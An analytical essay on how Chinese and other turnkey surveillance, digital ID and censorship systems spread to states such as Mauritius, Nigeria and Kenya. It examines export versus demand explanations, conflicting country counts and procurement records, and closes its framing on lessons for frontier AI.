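# How ready-made systems for surveillance, identity and welfare spread between states, and what this suggests about frontier AI

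## What these systems are and how their spread is counted

Many states now govern people partly through data. Cameras track cars and faces through a city, equipment inside the telephone network inspects internet traffic, fingerprint databases identify people, and software ranks households by poverty. These layers form a governance stack, with sensors or records at the bottom, then networks and databases, then identity checks and decision software. Governing with data and AI is a different subject from "AI governance", which usually means rules for AI.

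Few governments design all of their surveillance, identity and welfare systems themselves. They buy or borrow much of what they use as turnkey systems, which are complete packages of equipment, software and installation, often with training and finance. Chinese, Western and Japanese firms sell them, and development banks lend for digital identity and welfare systems. How a government uses these systems depends a good deal on whether courts, legislatures, the press and civil society can reliably prevent misuse. Where they cannot, the government works under weak checks. Such governments will also want frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some may turn to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's consent. The spread of turnkey systems is a precedent for how these governments might acquire and use frontier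 AI.

### Four kinds of product

A safe city system is a police platform that connects cameras, face or number-plate recognition and a command centre. Vendors also sell it as a smart city system. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2020) describes its core as software that combines criminal records, other government databases and camera feeds for officers in one or more control rooms. One company usually supplies the core and others add parts, and a project can include both Chinese and Western equipment. The largest supplier is the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Its *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven* lists cameras and video storage, traffic checkpoints, videoconferencing for commanders and a cloud data centre for the island state of Mauritius.

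Network filtering works on internet traffic, mainly through deep packet inspection equipment, which sits inside a network, examines data as it passes, and can log, slow or block it. Feldstein (2022) reports in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* that Pakistan's government bought a system for monitoring online traffic from the Canadian firm Sandvine for $18.5 million. Network operators also use deep packet inspection for routine traffic management, so its presence alone does not prove censorship.

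A digital ID system records a whole population, usually with fingerprints or images of the face or iris, and lets agencies and firms check who someone is. The book *Democratising spy watching* describes one example, a smart card that Mauritius planned in 2013 with a link to a central biometric database.

A social registry is a database of households that officials use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Many poor households have no payslip to check, so programmes often estimate their poverty with a proxy means test. A surveyor records visible traits, such as roofing material or family size, and a formula combines them into a weighted sum that predicts the household's spending. Statisticians work out the weights beforehand from a smaller survey of what households actually spend. Families whose predicted spending is below a cut-off qualify. A destitute family under a good roof may score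 too high and get nothing. Exclusion error is the share of people entitled to a benefit whom the system leaves out, for this or any other reason.

### From contract to use

Adoption has four stages: contract, installation, operation and use for a given purpose. Suppose a mayor who wants fewer robberies signs a contract for a thousand cameras, face recognition and a command centre, on credit from a foreign state bank. The seller announces the deal within the week, and a researcher who works from announcements adds the country to a list. Crews then put up poles and lay cable, though installation can stall halfway. Operation begins when pictures reach the control room and somebody watches them. Face recognition may still be idle at that point, because it needs a database of faces to search and the police may not have loaded one. Once the system is running, officers may use it to trace stolen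 cars and never to follow an opposition politician, or they may do both, so evidence that they trace cars doesn't show that they follow politicians. By this time the city may also face lock-in, a dependence on the supplier that makes it hard to change the system or leave.

The early stages are publicly documented in Mauritius. Huawei made an unsolicited bid in 2015 and signed its commercial contract in December 2017, according to AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese state finance. Completion was due in June 2019. National auditors found the project still not fully operational 18 months after that date, as the newspaper L'Express reported in *Rapport de l'Audit- Safe City* (2021). By late January 2021, acceptance tests had covered the cameras at 756 of 2,000 sites, and one of seven sub-command centres was in service. A dataset that dates adoption from the contract would therefore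 record it more than three years before the police had a fully operational system. The island's previous camera network did become operational, but AidData records that its images were too coarse for automated analysis, so staff had to review the video by hand.

The number of countries that have a technology can also be larger than the number known to use it for censorship. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) cites research that found Huawei's traffic-inspection equipment in 72 countries and documented its use for censorship in at least 18. In the other 54, the equipment may only manage traffic, or the censorship may have gone unnoticed.

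### How a system passes from state to state

Political scientists who study how policies spread usually distinguish four mechanisms. Learning means that officials act on results they see elsewhere. For example, a mayor might read the falling crime figures that vendors advertise from Kenya or Ecuador and order the same system. Competition means that states act for fear of falling behind. Feldstein, drawing on the scholar Akın Ünver, describes states turning to a rival's supplier to match what the rival has just acquired. Coercion covers outside pressure, including conditions on money. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, published by the think tank CSIS, notes that Chinese state banks often lend on terms that require Chinese suppliers, though such terms determine whom a government buys from and not necessarily whether it buys at all. Emulation means copying a model for its prestige, with little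 regard to results. One case may be Venezuela's "fatherland card", an identity card that the government developed with the Chinese firm ZTE after Venezuelans had seen China's own system.

It may also be a case of learning. Carter and Carter quote a Venezuelan adviser who said that what they saw in China "changed everything", and that the aim was to control citizens. Officials who came home convinced that such a card delivers control had drawn a lesson from results. The labels are harder to apply than to define, because most of the evidence on this trade doesn't show how officials make their decisions.

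Much of the literature therefore uses a coarser contrast between supply push, which explains spread by what sellers and lenders want, and demand pull, which explains it by what buyers want. Coercion counts as supply push. The other three mechanisms mostly start with the buyer, though a persuasive seller can prompt any of them. Greitens finds signs of both in her data.

### Why the totals disagree

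Published counts of countries with these systems, from around 2019 and 2020, range from 47 to more than 100. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* (Hicks, 2022), a review for the British foreign ministry, groups the counts by definition: 47 to 65 countries for the "AI surveillance" parts of smart cities, at least 80 for security platforms that integrate data, and over 100 for Chinese smart city technology in general. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) presented the best-known index, and *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) revised it.

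| What a country had to have | Countries | Period | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| State use of AI surveillance, from any seller | 75 of 176 | mostly 2017–2019 | Feldstein |
| The same, with a Chinese supplier | 63 | mostly 2017–2019 | Feldstein |
| A Chinese police platform with data integration and a command centre | at least 80 | 2008–2019 | Greitens |
| A Huawei "safe city solution" | over 100, including "regions" | 2018 | Huawei, quoted by Greitens |
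| A Huawei technology project with the government | 64 | 2000–2017 | Carter and Carter |
| AI or big-data surveillance of the public, from any seller | 97 of 179 | mostly 2017–2022 | Feldstein |

The range of 47 to 65 may come from misreading the size of a sample as a count of buyers. In 2018 the American watchdog Freedom House assessed 65 countries and found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 18 of them. A year later Feldstein checked the same 65 countries and found it in 47.

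Feldstein searched news reports, company documents and academic and NGO work for evidence of AI surveillance in each country. Safe city platforms, face recognition and data-driven policing all qualified. He recorded only whether a country had any documented use, so China counts the same as a country where a single city has bought a system. He did this because he thought the evidence was too thin to grade countries by how much they use.

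Greitens found Chinese platforms in at least 80 countries, while Feldstein found Chinese suppliers in 63, even though her definition was narrower and excluded cities that had merely bought cameras. The difference probably comes from how they searched. Her team read corporate, government and press sources in four languages, including Chinese, and counted every adoption since 2008. Feldstein wanted a recent snapshot, had one full-time researcher and some volunteers, and left out countries where the evidence was only circumstantial.

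Huawei made the largest claim, of over 700 cities, in its annual report for 2018, but declined to give Greitens a list of the countries. She notes that Chinese vendors have reason to exaggerate, and expects the truth to lie between Huawei's number and the 18, 43 and 52 countries in reports by Western research groups. The count also depends on what qualifies as surveillance technology. In testimony to a US commission, Greitens (2025), in *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, places North Korea among the first recipients of Chinese surveillance technology because Huawei helped to build a mobile phone network there that could monitor its users. By that standard, a good deal of ordinary telecommunications equipment would count.

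"AI" is no better defined. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, from the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, argued that the 2019 index counted both too much and too little. Some of the index's sources described ordinary network cameras, including installations from 2009 with no AI. But the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision was already selling cameras with built-in AI in nearly every country, so a count based on availability would have been far higher than 75. Feldstein removed the faulty entries and replied that he meant to count government use at scale, such as a thousand linked cameras in a capital, rather than a handful bought by one police department.

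The count rose to 97 countries in the 2022 edition partly because the systems had spread and partly because Feldstein added social media monitoring as a category. His description of the data also doesn't separate acquiring these capabilities from using them. He writes that the 97 governments "have acquired" them and, two sentences later, that they are "actively using" them.

### How researchers score political systems

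To study whether democracies or dictatorships buy these systems, researchers need a measure of how democratic each country is. The Polity project gives each country a yearly score from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Its coders judge how a country chooses its chief executive, what limits that executive faces, and how freely people can compete for political influence. They add up the country's points on a democracy scale and on an autocracy scale, then subtract the autocracy total from the democracy total.

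Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of country experts narrow questions, such as whether the government censors the press or obeys its high court. A statistical model combines the answers, corrects for experts who mark more harshly than others, and produces indices from 0 to 1. Researchers also use V-Dem's data to sort countries into four classes. Closed autocracies hold no real multiparty elections for those who govern, while electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that are unfair. Electoral democracies hold free and fair multiparty elections, and liberal democracies also constrain the government through law, courts and parliament.

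Feldstein used the names of these classes in his first index but set his own boundaries between them. The Carnegie Endowment, which published the index, explains in *AI Global Surveillance Technology* that he averaged V-Dem's electoral index with scores from Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit, then divided the resulting scale at 2.5, 5 and 8. For 2022 he used V-Dem's own classification, so a country could change class between editions with no change in its politics. The two headline results also measure different things. In 2019 Feldstein reported that 51 per cent of advanced democracies had AI surveillance, against 37 per cent of closed autocracies. In 2022 he reported that 52 of the 97 countries with such systems were democracies, a figure that depends partly on how many democracies there are.

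### What secrecy does to the data

Contracts for these systems can be kept secret even in countries that score well on democracy. Mauritius has long had a reputation as one of Africa's model democracies, and its constitution gives state auditors access to all public accounts. When they asked for the Safe City leases, the police refused, citing a confidentiality clause. The columnist Lex showed in *Can an ICAC investigation override the constitutional powers of the Director of Audit?* (2021) that the clause required the recipient to keep proprietary information "in strict confidence" and away from third parties. The clause was in a lease between the police and Mauritius Telecom, the local company that operates the system. Huawei was not a party to it. Kasenally (2022), in *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project*, adds that the government had exempted the project from competitive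 bidding on national security grounds, and that the clause shielded the contract from questions.

Chinese finance often comes with confidentiality clauses, Kasenally writes, but other suppliers use them too. The left-wing party Lalit reports in *Mauritian Companies getting share of MNIC contract revealed* that a minister declined to name subcontractors for Mauritius's national identity card because the contract with a Singaporean body forbade disclosure.

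The same project can therefore be given several different values. AidData records a Chinese state loan of $73.7 million for the Mauritian system. The two main leases come to $456 million over twenty years. Payments up to June 2020 were about 760 million rupees, which Kasenally converts to $25 million, and the auditors could not verify even those. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, put spending on Chinese smart city surveillance by 11 African countries at $2 billion or more, as Inter Press Service reported in *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026). The study's figure for Mauritius is $456 million, exactly the sum of the two leases, so at least that part of the total appears to be what a government has promised to pay over twenty years rather than what it has spent.

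Outsiders know this much about Mauritius because its auditors publish their findings, opposition members ask questions and newspapers print the answers. The same clause in a closed state may leave no public record. Feldstein excluded some countries for lack of verifiable evidence, including Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan, but also Peru and Hungary. Missing records may therefore explain some of the gap between the figures of 51 per cent for advanced democracies and 37 per cent for closed autocracies.

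## The view that China exports its own model of surveillance

The most familiar supply-push explanation is that China exports its way of governing along with its equipment. In *China's Global 'Concierge Services' for Fellow Authoritarians*, Walker (2026) argues that China's "intrusive aid" to Russia, Iran and other states spreads autocratic practices, including secrecy, censorship, surveillance and corruption.

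The argument for this view starts inside China, where police and censors are the surveillance industry's first customers. Their orders pay for research and let engineers test products on a very large population. Firms can then sell the same products abroad at little extra cost, an effect that Martin Beraja and co-authors have looked for in trade statistics. Chinese state banks lend foreign governments the money to buy from these firms. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, signs agreements with foreign police forces and trains their officers. A mayor who only wanted fewer robberies may end up with equipment designed for a state without independent courts, and with officers trained by that state's police. Nobody in Beijing has to order the mayor to adopt Chinese practices, because they are the easiest to follow when the equipment, loans and training all come from China.

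### How the package works

Governments usually pay for these systems with cheap loans. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives the example of a $250 million loan to a government from the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), a state bank. As a condition of the loan, the government must buy cameras from Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services.

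AidData has collected the public terms of Nigeria's purchase. In August 2010 the government signed a $470 million contract with ZTE for a National Public Security Communication System. Four months later China Eximbank lent it $399.5 million, or 85 per cent of the price, and Nigeria undertook to pay the rest. The loan runs for 20 years at 2.5 per cent interest, with no repayments of principal for the first seven years. AidData calculates a "grant element" of 52 per cent, meaning the share of the loan that amounts to a gift because Nigeria pays less than it would at a reference rate of interest. By that measure China gave Nigeria about $209 million towards the purchase, though a lower reference rate would reduce that figure. Mauritius Telecom borrowed on similar terms, at 2 per cent over 20 years, and the Mauritian government guaranteed the debt, so taxpayers carry the risk.

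In both countries the buyer signed with the Chinese company three or four months before anyone signed the loan. The bank financed a choice the buyer had already made, although the prospect of cheap credit may well have influenced that choice.

The contractor then supplies and installs the equipment. ZTE's contract in Nigeria covered a national telephone and data network for the security services, with 675 base stations and room for 1.5 million lines. It also covered about 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Abuja and Lagos, videoconferencing for police commands, police databases, and an emergency call system. More recent deals are closer to what people usually mean by a safe city. Shinn (2026) reports in *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa* that Guinea has borrowed from China Eximbank to put surveillance equipment at 324 sites in eight cities. He adds that at least 26 African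 countries have Chinese safe city systems that are "operational, planned, or stalled".

Once the command centre opens, the buyer's police normally run it with the supplier's help. Kasenally quotes Feldstein as saying that Huawei offers support to "set up, operate and manage" such systems. It can be hard to tell who controls the data. The Mauritian government said that the police had custody of the Safe City recordings. According to AidData, police officers then testified in court that Mauritius Telecom held them, and the company replied that they were at a government data centre. None of them said that Huawei held the recordings or that they were in China, but the conflicting accounts show how little outsiders could check.

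The buyer then needs someone to maintain the system, and the company that built the command centre is the obvious candidate, which is one route to lock-in. The buyer also owes the bank money whether or not the system works. Nigeria's network lay idle for years because it cost too much to run and maintain, yet at the end of 2020 the country still owed $307 million for it. The debt gives Nigeria a reason to stay on good terms with its creditor, but it doesn't oblige the police to carry out surveillance.

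### What eleven African governments bought

In March 2026, the Institute of Development Studies published a study of systems that recognise faces or number plates in public places. It published the study with the African Digital Rights Network, a group of activists, analysts and academics from 20 African countries. Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi edited it, and the Open Society Foundation paid for it, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*.

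The researchers' findings on suppliers are good evidence for the export view. Chinese companies supplied all 11 African countries studied, the South China Morning Post reports. South Korea and Russia supplied three each, and no other country supplied more than two, according to *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026). Soft loans from Chinese banks financed most of the equipment. However, the researchers set out to map Chinese surveillance, as their subtitle shows, so its presence in all 11 countries may not be typical of the other 44 on the continent.

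The spending figures are less reliable. Ozibo lists the study's figures for each country, and the last column below shows spending per camera.

| Country | Spending ($ million) | Smart cameras | Dollars per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 | 47,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 | 110,000 |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 | 110,000 |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 | 131,000 |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 | 38,000 |
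| Senegal | 167 | 500 | 334,000 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 | 327,000 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | not specified | |
| Algeria | not specified | 5,000 | |
| Rwanda | not specified | 849 | |

The nine amounts add up to $1.93 billion, a little under the $2.1 billion total that Ozibo gives. The researchers regard their total as a minimum. In a note carried by Inter Press Service, they explain that they had no figures for two countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine, and that governments often keep this spending secret.

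But some of the figures are probably too high for what they are meant to measure. The researchers describe Nigeria's $470 million as spending on AI face and number-plate recognition. Onyeagoro (2026), in *Nigeria Emerges as Africa’s Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology*, traces the money to the ZTE contract of 2010. A large part of that contract was for a telephone network, and AidData's description of it mentions neither kind of recognition. The figure of 10,000 smart cameras for Nigeria seems to come from a separate project. Onyeagoro also describes how Lagos State added 10,000 cameras with face recognition in 2019.

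Nigeria and Mauritius together make up nearly half of the itemised total, and Mauritius's $456 million is a twenty-year lease commitment. The cost per camera also varies more than thirtyfold, from about $10,000 in Egypt to $334,000 in Senegal. Prices alone can hardly explain that range, so some of the sums must include radio networks, buildings or years of service, while others cover little more than cameras. The study is therefore much better evidence that Chinese companies and banks dominate this market in these countries than it is of how much African states have spent on AI surveillance.

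### Police agreements and training

If China were exporting a way of policing, its police ought to be involved as well as its companies. *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* (Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz, 2026) identifies at least 205 cooperation agreements that China's Ministry of Public Security signed with at least 74 countries between 2006 and 2025. The evidence comes from signing ceremonies, press releases, news reports and the ministry's website. Of these agreements, 170 were bilateral, and most of the rest were made through regional bodies. For 2008 to 2018, the paper counts 122 agreements, close to the ministry's own count of 126. In 2023, Chinese sources claimed over 400 agreements with 110 countries, but that figure also included agreements between whole governments.

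Chinese police training has reached more countries than formal agreements have. Zhuang and colleagues count 138 countries whose police have received it. *China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025) describes these programmes as integral to Beijing's strategy to remake global security. Countries that sign agreements also tend to receive training and high-level visits, which suggests a coordinated policy.

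The bilateral agreements cover more ordinary matters than the export view might suggest. Of the 170 agreements, 69 cover transnational crime, 61 drugs, 57 counterterrorism and 51 border control. Another 31 deal with protecting Chinese citizens and projects abroad. The 52 agreements on building up police forces are the most closely linked to the equipment trade, because they can include joint training, trade in equipment and technical support for local police. Even these agreements don't establish that officers took a course on the cameras their government had bought. The claim that Chinese police teach buyers to use Chinese systems is plausible, but it needs evidence that ties particular courses to particular systems.

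Some agreements do contain Chinese political ideas. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is a security bloc that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states. Seventeen of the ministry's 24 agreements under it concern counterterrorism and the "three evils", the Communist Party's name for terrorism, separatism and extremism. A police force that adopts this category has accepted a Chinese view of which people are dangerous, one that groups separatists with terrorists.

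However, the list of partners makes it difficult to treat every agreement as a sign of Chinese influence. Vietnam, Cambodia, Myanmar and Russia have signed the most, and the United States comes fifth. In 2006 the American attorney general signed five memorandums with the ministry on subjects including counterterrorism, immigration, drugs and cybercrime. Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland have signed agreements too. In Europe, police "capacity-building" has often meant joint patrols, as under a 2015 agreement that brought Chinese officers to Italy in the tourist season. Six of the eight most frequent partners share a border with China, and neighbours need to cooperate on smuggling and migration whatever their politics. Zhuang and colleagues also find that the ministry is willing to adapt its agreements to partners' requests.

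### A national firewall with updates

The best evidence for the export view comes from internet filtering. In September 2025 a leak exposed 572 gibibytes of internal documents, source code and programs from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, and MESA, a related laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) write that Geedge builds censorship software for China and for foreign authoritarian governments. The research group InterSecLab studied more than 100,000 of the documents and identified government customers in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country it could not name. Pakistan had earlier bought from Sandvine.

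Internet providers install the equipment in their own data centres, where it performs deep packet inspection on all their customers' traffic. Encryption hides what people write, but different programs still open connections and send data in recognisable ways, which a filter can compare with a list of known patterns, or signatures. This matters most for virtual private networks (VPNs), which send traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere so that the local provider can't see which sites a person visits. If the tunnel matches a signature, the filter can block it.

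The leaked documents show Geedge hardware in Myanmar, in the data centres of Frontiir, an internet provider that had received investment from Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom. The hardware could track people online and block websites and VPNs, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Frontiir denied helping with censorship or surveillance.

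A filter like this goes out of date quickly because VPN makers change their software to escape it, so Geedge's customers depend on its staff to keep up. According to a summary of the leak by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, Geedge employees take popular circumvention tools apart to learn how their traffic looks, then write signatures that block them. An internal document lists nine commercial VPNs as "resolved" and gives staff methods for identifying and filtering the traffic of each. A government that buys the system benefits from this work without hiring engineers to do it. At a meeting in July 2024 in Urumqi, the capital of China's Xinjiang region, participants called the effort against circumvention a "long-term struggle and technical confrontation". Geedge planned to supply clients worldwide with features it developed for Xinjiang, where the state keeps the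 mostly Muslim Uyghur population under intense surveillance, but we can't tell from the plan which features reached which country.

InterSecLab concludes that a government can now buy a national firewall that would previously have taken years to engineer. According to Lantern's summary of InterSecLab's report, the MESA laboratory had spent more than ten years on the underlying research, and its link with Geedge gives foreign customers indirect access to whatever it develops next. This illustrates the first step of the export argument, since censorship in China funds a product and work on censoring Xinjiang is meant to improve the version that foreigners use.

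Internal documents can exaggerate what a product does, as sales brochures can, but this leak has been scrutinised unusually closely. Amnesty International, the campaign group Justice for Myanmar and several newspapers examined the documents alongside InterSecLab, according to GFW Report's *Geedge & MESA Leak*. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) later analysed the code of a core component of the firewall in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*. They say this is the first code analysis of such a component from any national censorship system. Access to the code lets researchers test what the software can do without relying on the company's description, though not how a particular government has configured it.

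### Does selling the tool mean spreading the model?

The main objection to the export view is that sellers may have ordinary motives. A company that sells a firewall to Myanmar's military government may simply want the money. A bank that exists to promote exports will lend for cameras as it does for railways and power stations, and require Chinese contractors in each case. The sellers also do not all have the same relationship to the state. AidData classes ZTE as state-owned but Huawei as private, while CSIS groups Huawei with China's state-owned enterprises. Buyers have their own reasons too, as Kenya did when it bought its Safe City system.

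In DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), Bulelani Jili takes a middle position, attributing the technology's spread to Chinese diplomacy, technological ambition and corporate power, and also to demand within African countries. But Jili warns that talk of African choice "romanticizes" that choice when it ignores the constraints on it. A finance ministry still makes a choice when it can borrow at 2.5 per cent for a Chinese system and perhaps not at all for another, but its options are limited.

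There is nevertheless direct evidence that Chinese leaders want their police to have more influence abroad. In 2017 Xi Jinping urged officials to adopt a "global vision" in national security work. In 2019 China's internal security agencies were called on to build a new system of international police cooperation. The Washington Examiner's *How China has expanded its use of police power abroad* reports that the accompanying discussions encouraged "foreign police training with Chinese characteristics" and greater international influence for China's police. China has used the Global Security Initiative, which Xi launched in 2022, to build a new structure for police cooperation centred on an annual forum in the city of Lianyungang (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Chinese state media present technology as part of what China offers other countries. In Global Times' *Foreign officials highlight China’s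 growing role in global public security cooperation* (2026), officials at that September's forum praise China for providing other countries with "advanced policing technology and resources".

These statements show that China's leaders want to influence how other countries do their policing and are glad to supply the tools, but not that they want other countries to be governed as China is. The timing also suggests that the process didn't start with a plan of Xi's. The ministry signed 23 agreements in 2010, more than in any other year, and Nigeria signed with ZTE that summer, but Xi became leader only in late 2012. His directives seem to have given a political purpose to activity that was already under way.

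Knowing which of these aims China has would help predict what it will do. If Beijing mainly wanted to convert other governments, it should offer its best terms where it hopes for political change and press much the same practices on everyone. If it mainly wanted customers, influence and secure borders, it would lend widely, adapt to each partner and care little how the police use the equipment. The evidence fits this second set of aims better, since China's police agreements vary with the partner and its partners include the United States and Switzerland. The "three evils" agreements with Central Asian states are the clearest exception. Whatever Beijing's aim, Geedge's customers may get a Chinese style of censorship, because the company's engineers decide what the next update can block.

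## The view that buyers' needs drive the spread

Bulelani Jili, who studies relations between China and Africa, argues that research on Chinese surveillance exports pays too much attention to the seller's aims and too little to the buyer's problems. *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* (Jili, 2026) lists those problems as crime, terrorism, urban disorder, weak police forces, tight budgets and a public that expects visible action. Police reform is slow, expensive and politically difficult, while a safe city system can be running much sooner and voters can see the cameras. On this view, Chinese firms win the contracts because their products are affordable, arrive quickly and come as a complete package with finance.

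Greitens found some statistical support for this view. Countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt Chinese police platforms, which she treats as a sign of demand from buyers. But countries of strategic importance to China were also more likely to adopt them, and local needs don't easily explain that. Even the link with crime is not purely a matter of demand, since sellers would also target countries where crime is high. Greitens adds that the decision is often made by city officials rather than diplomats or security experts. Many of these city officials share the concerns about privacy and democracy but care more about violent crime.

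### Kenya's search for a police system

Kenya is Jili's main example. In September 2013 the Somali militant group al-Shabaab attacked the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi. The attack killed 67 people and put politicians under extreme pressure to find solutions, according to Coda Story. In May 2014, the government chose Safaricom, Kenya's largest telephone company, to build a police surveillance network, and Safaricom brought in Huawei.

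The government had been looking for a new police communication system since 2002. The police were using equipment that was three decades old, according to the Kenya National Assembly's *Report of the Departmental Committee on Administration and National Security* (2014). Tetra Radio won the first tender, for a radio network, but never paid the $5.2 million fee, and the regulator cancelled its licence.

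In February 2012, 19 months before Westgate, the government advertised for a much larger system with surveillance and a command centre. Only Chinese firms could bid, because a loan already negotiated with China's government was to fund the system. The High Court of Kenya's *Judicial Review Case No. 441 of 2013* records ZTE's account of what happened next. ZTE scored 76.7 out of 80 in the technical evaluation and Huawei scored 61.76. Huawei challenged the result before a review board, lost, and then filed a court case that it later withdrew.

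In October 2013, the month after the Westgate attack, the interior ministry rejected ZTE's price and cancelled the tender. The ministry's lawyers said the budget was $100 million. The judgment describes ZTE's price as 106 per cent of the budget in one passage and 106 per cent above it in another, so the price may have been slightly over the budget or about twice the budget.

The attack therefore can't explain why Kenya first wanted police cameras. It does help to explain why the next purchase went so fast.

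### A contract in 45 days

After a tender that took 20 months and produced nothing, the police asked a security tender committee on 24 March 2014 for permission to buy from a single company without competition. The committee agreed the next day, and the ministry immediately invited Safaricom to bid. Safaricom won the contract on 8 May, 45 days after the police made their request.

Kenyan law allowed a direct award if the need was urgent and other methods were impractical. The buyer also had to show that it could not have foreseen the urgency and had not caused it by its own delay. The ministry cited terrorism, violent robbery, kidnapping and carjacking. The condition about delay looks hard to meet for a government that had failed for 12 years to replace its police radios, but the procurement regulator found the award lawful.

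Members of parliament (MPs) put the contract on hold in June. They objected to the lack of competition, doubted Safaricom's technical ability and feared that its foreign ownership could allow espionage (Business Daily, *House suspends Safaricom’s security tender*). Safaricom then told them that it had chosen Huawei to supply the equipment because no other supplier could deliver within four months. Evaluators had disqualified Huawei from a similar tender two years earlier (The Standard, *Safaricom reveals Huawei involvement in CCTV tender*), but it now had the work through a subcontract, without a new public tender.

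In July the MPs' committee recommended approval and asked for the system to be extended to the whole country as soon as possible, which would cost about another 21 billion shillings. The committee accepted outside consultants' view that the loss of privacy was a "necessary evil". It made no recommendation on their other point, that Kenya had no legal framework for using the system's information as evidence. Its chairman proposed linking the system to a national biometric database. The politicians who were supposed to scrutinise the purchase asked for more surveillance than the seller had offered, which supports the demand-side view.

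### Who paid for it

Jili writes that a cheap loan from China Eximbank financed the Kenyan system, but the parliamentary inquiry describes a different arrangement. Safaricom priced the project at 14.9 billion shillings (about $170 million) before tax, and offered to raise the money itself and build the system at cost. Tax brought the total to 18.8 billion. Kenya was to cover 6.75 billion of this by giving Safaricom radio spectrum, which the company wanted for its commercial 4G network. The remaining 12 billion would come from the police budget over four years, after a one-year grace period. Safaricom told the MPs that it would charge 11.5 per cent interest, but the Treasury's planned instalments cover only the principal.

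Chinese state loans do appear in the cancelled 2012 tender and in a later project at Konza, a new town about 60 kilometres from Nairobi. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan* describes the Konza project, which includes a data centre and a "Public Safe City" component.

| Project | How Kenya chose the supplier | Source of finance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
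| Police surveillance tender, 2012 | Competition among Chinese firms only | Chinese government loan | Cancelled in October 2013 |
| Police surveillance network, 2014 | Direct award to Safaricom, which chose Huawei | Credit from Safaricom, and spectrum | In place by 2016 |
| Konza data centre and smart city, 2017 | Huawei and a Kenyan ministry proposed it together | China Eximbank loan at 2 per cent | First phase of data centre finished in July 2020 |

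Some Chinese money may still have reached the 2014 project. AidData's *Chinese Government provides $100 million grant for CCTV Installation Project* describes a grant that Kenya reportedly received in 2012, but does not establish whether it helped to pay for Huawei's cameras. Huawei or a Chinese bank could also have lent to Safaricom without the MPs hearing of it. But on the public evidence, Kenya cancelled a tender that came with a Chinese loan and seven months later chose a supplier that used Huawei, this time without a loan. Kenya evidently still wanted the system enough to go ahead without the loan. The case gives weaker support to the idea that buyers choose Chinese goods for the credit, because Safaricom said it chose Huawei for speed.

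### What Kenya got

Safaricom promised 1,500 cameras in Nairobi and 300 in Mombasa, three operations centres, internet links for 195 police stations, 7,000 handheld and desktop devices, and equipment for 600 vehicles. By 2016 Huawei had built a network that connected 1,800 cameras with 195 police stations and 7,600 officers, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Officers at police headquarters watch the live pictures. The Africa-China Reporting Project says the system was "put to the test" in January 2019, when al-Shabaab attacked a Nairobi hotel. The cameras could recognise faces and number plates, but the MPs found in 2014 that nobody had arranged to connect the system to the state's registration records to help identify suspects.

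In 2012 the Chinese company Nanjing Les won a contract for a smaller project of 42 cameras in central Nairobi. Government auditors found that Kenyan staff who went to China to learn the system had spent the visit inspecting parts, Jili reports in his paper for DFRLab. The control-room manual was in Chinese, and most of the cameras stopped working within months. The Auditor-General called the project a failure "despite the colossal amounts of public money spent", Nation reported in *City centre camera project a flop*.

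Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, argues that officials rarely take such failures as evidence against the technology and tend to see them as a reason to buy more. The dates of the Konza project fit this pattern, since the auditors reported on the Nairobi cameras in February 2017 and Huawei's Konza contract followed in June. But different ministries ran the two projects, and Huawei's police network was working by then, so the officials behind Konza may have been copying a success.

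### One purchase with several purposes

Jili describes demand as a mixture of security needs, political interests and commercial opportunity. The Kenyan contract shows that one purchase can serve all three. The police got modern radios and a command centre. President Uhuru Kenyatta got something to promote. The Standard's *MPs stop Uhuru’s Sh15 billion CCTV project* reports that he was already warning criminals to "run and hide" before MPs halted the project. Safaricom got spectrum for its commercial network. Each party had its own reason to want the contract signed, so they did not have to agree on what the system was for.

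Private gain need not involve corruption, and the MPs found no ulterior motive in the choice of Safaricom. But critics said the equipment in the earlier tender was overpriced, and ZTE alleged that business partners of a losing bidder had attended the meeting that rejected its offer. The High Court dismissed ZTE's case in July 2014.

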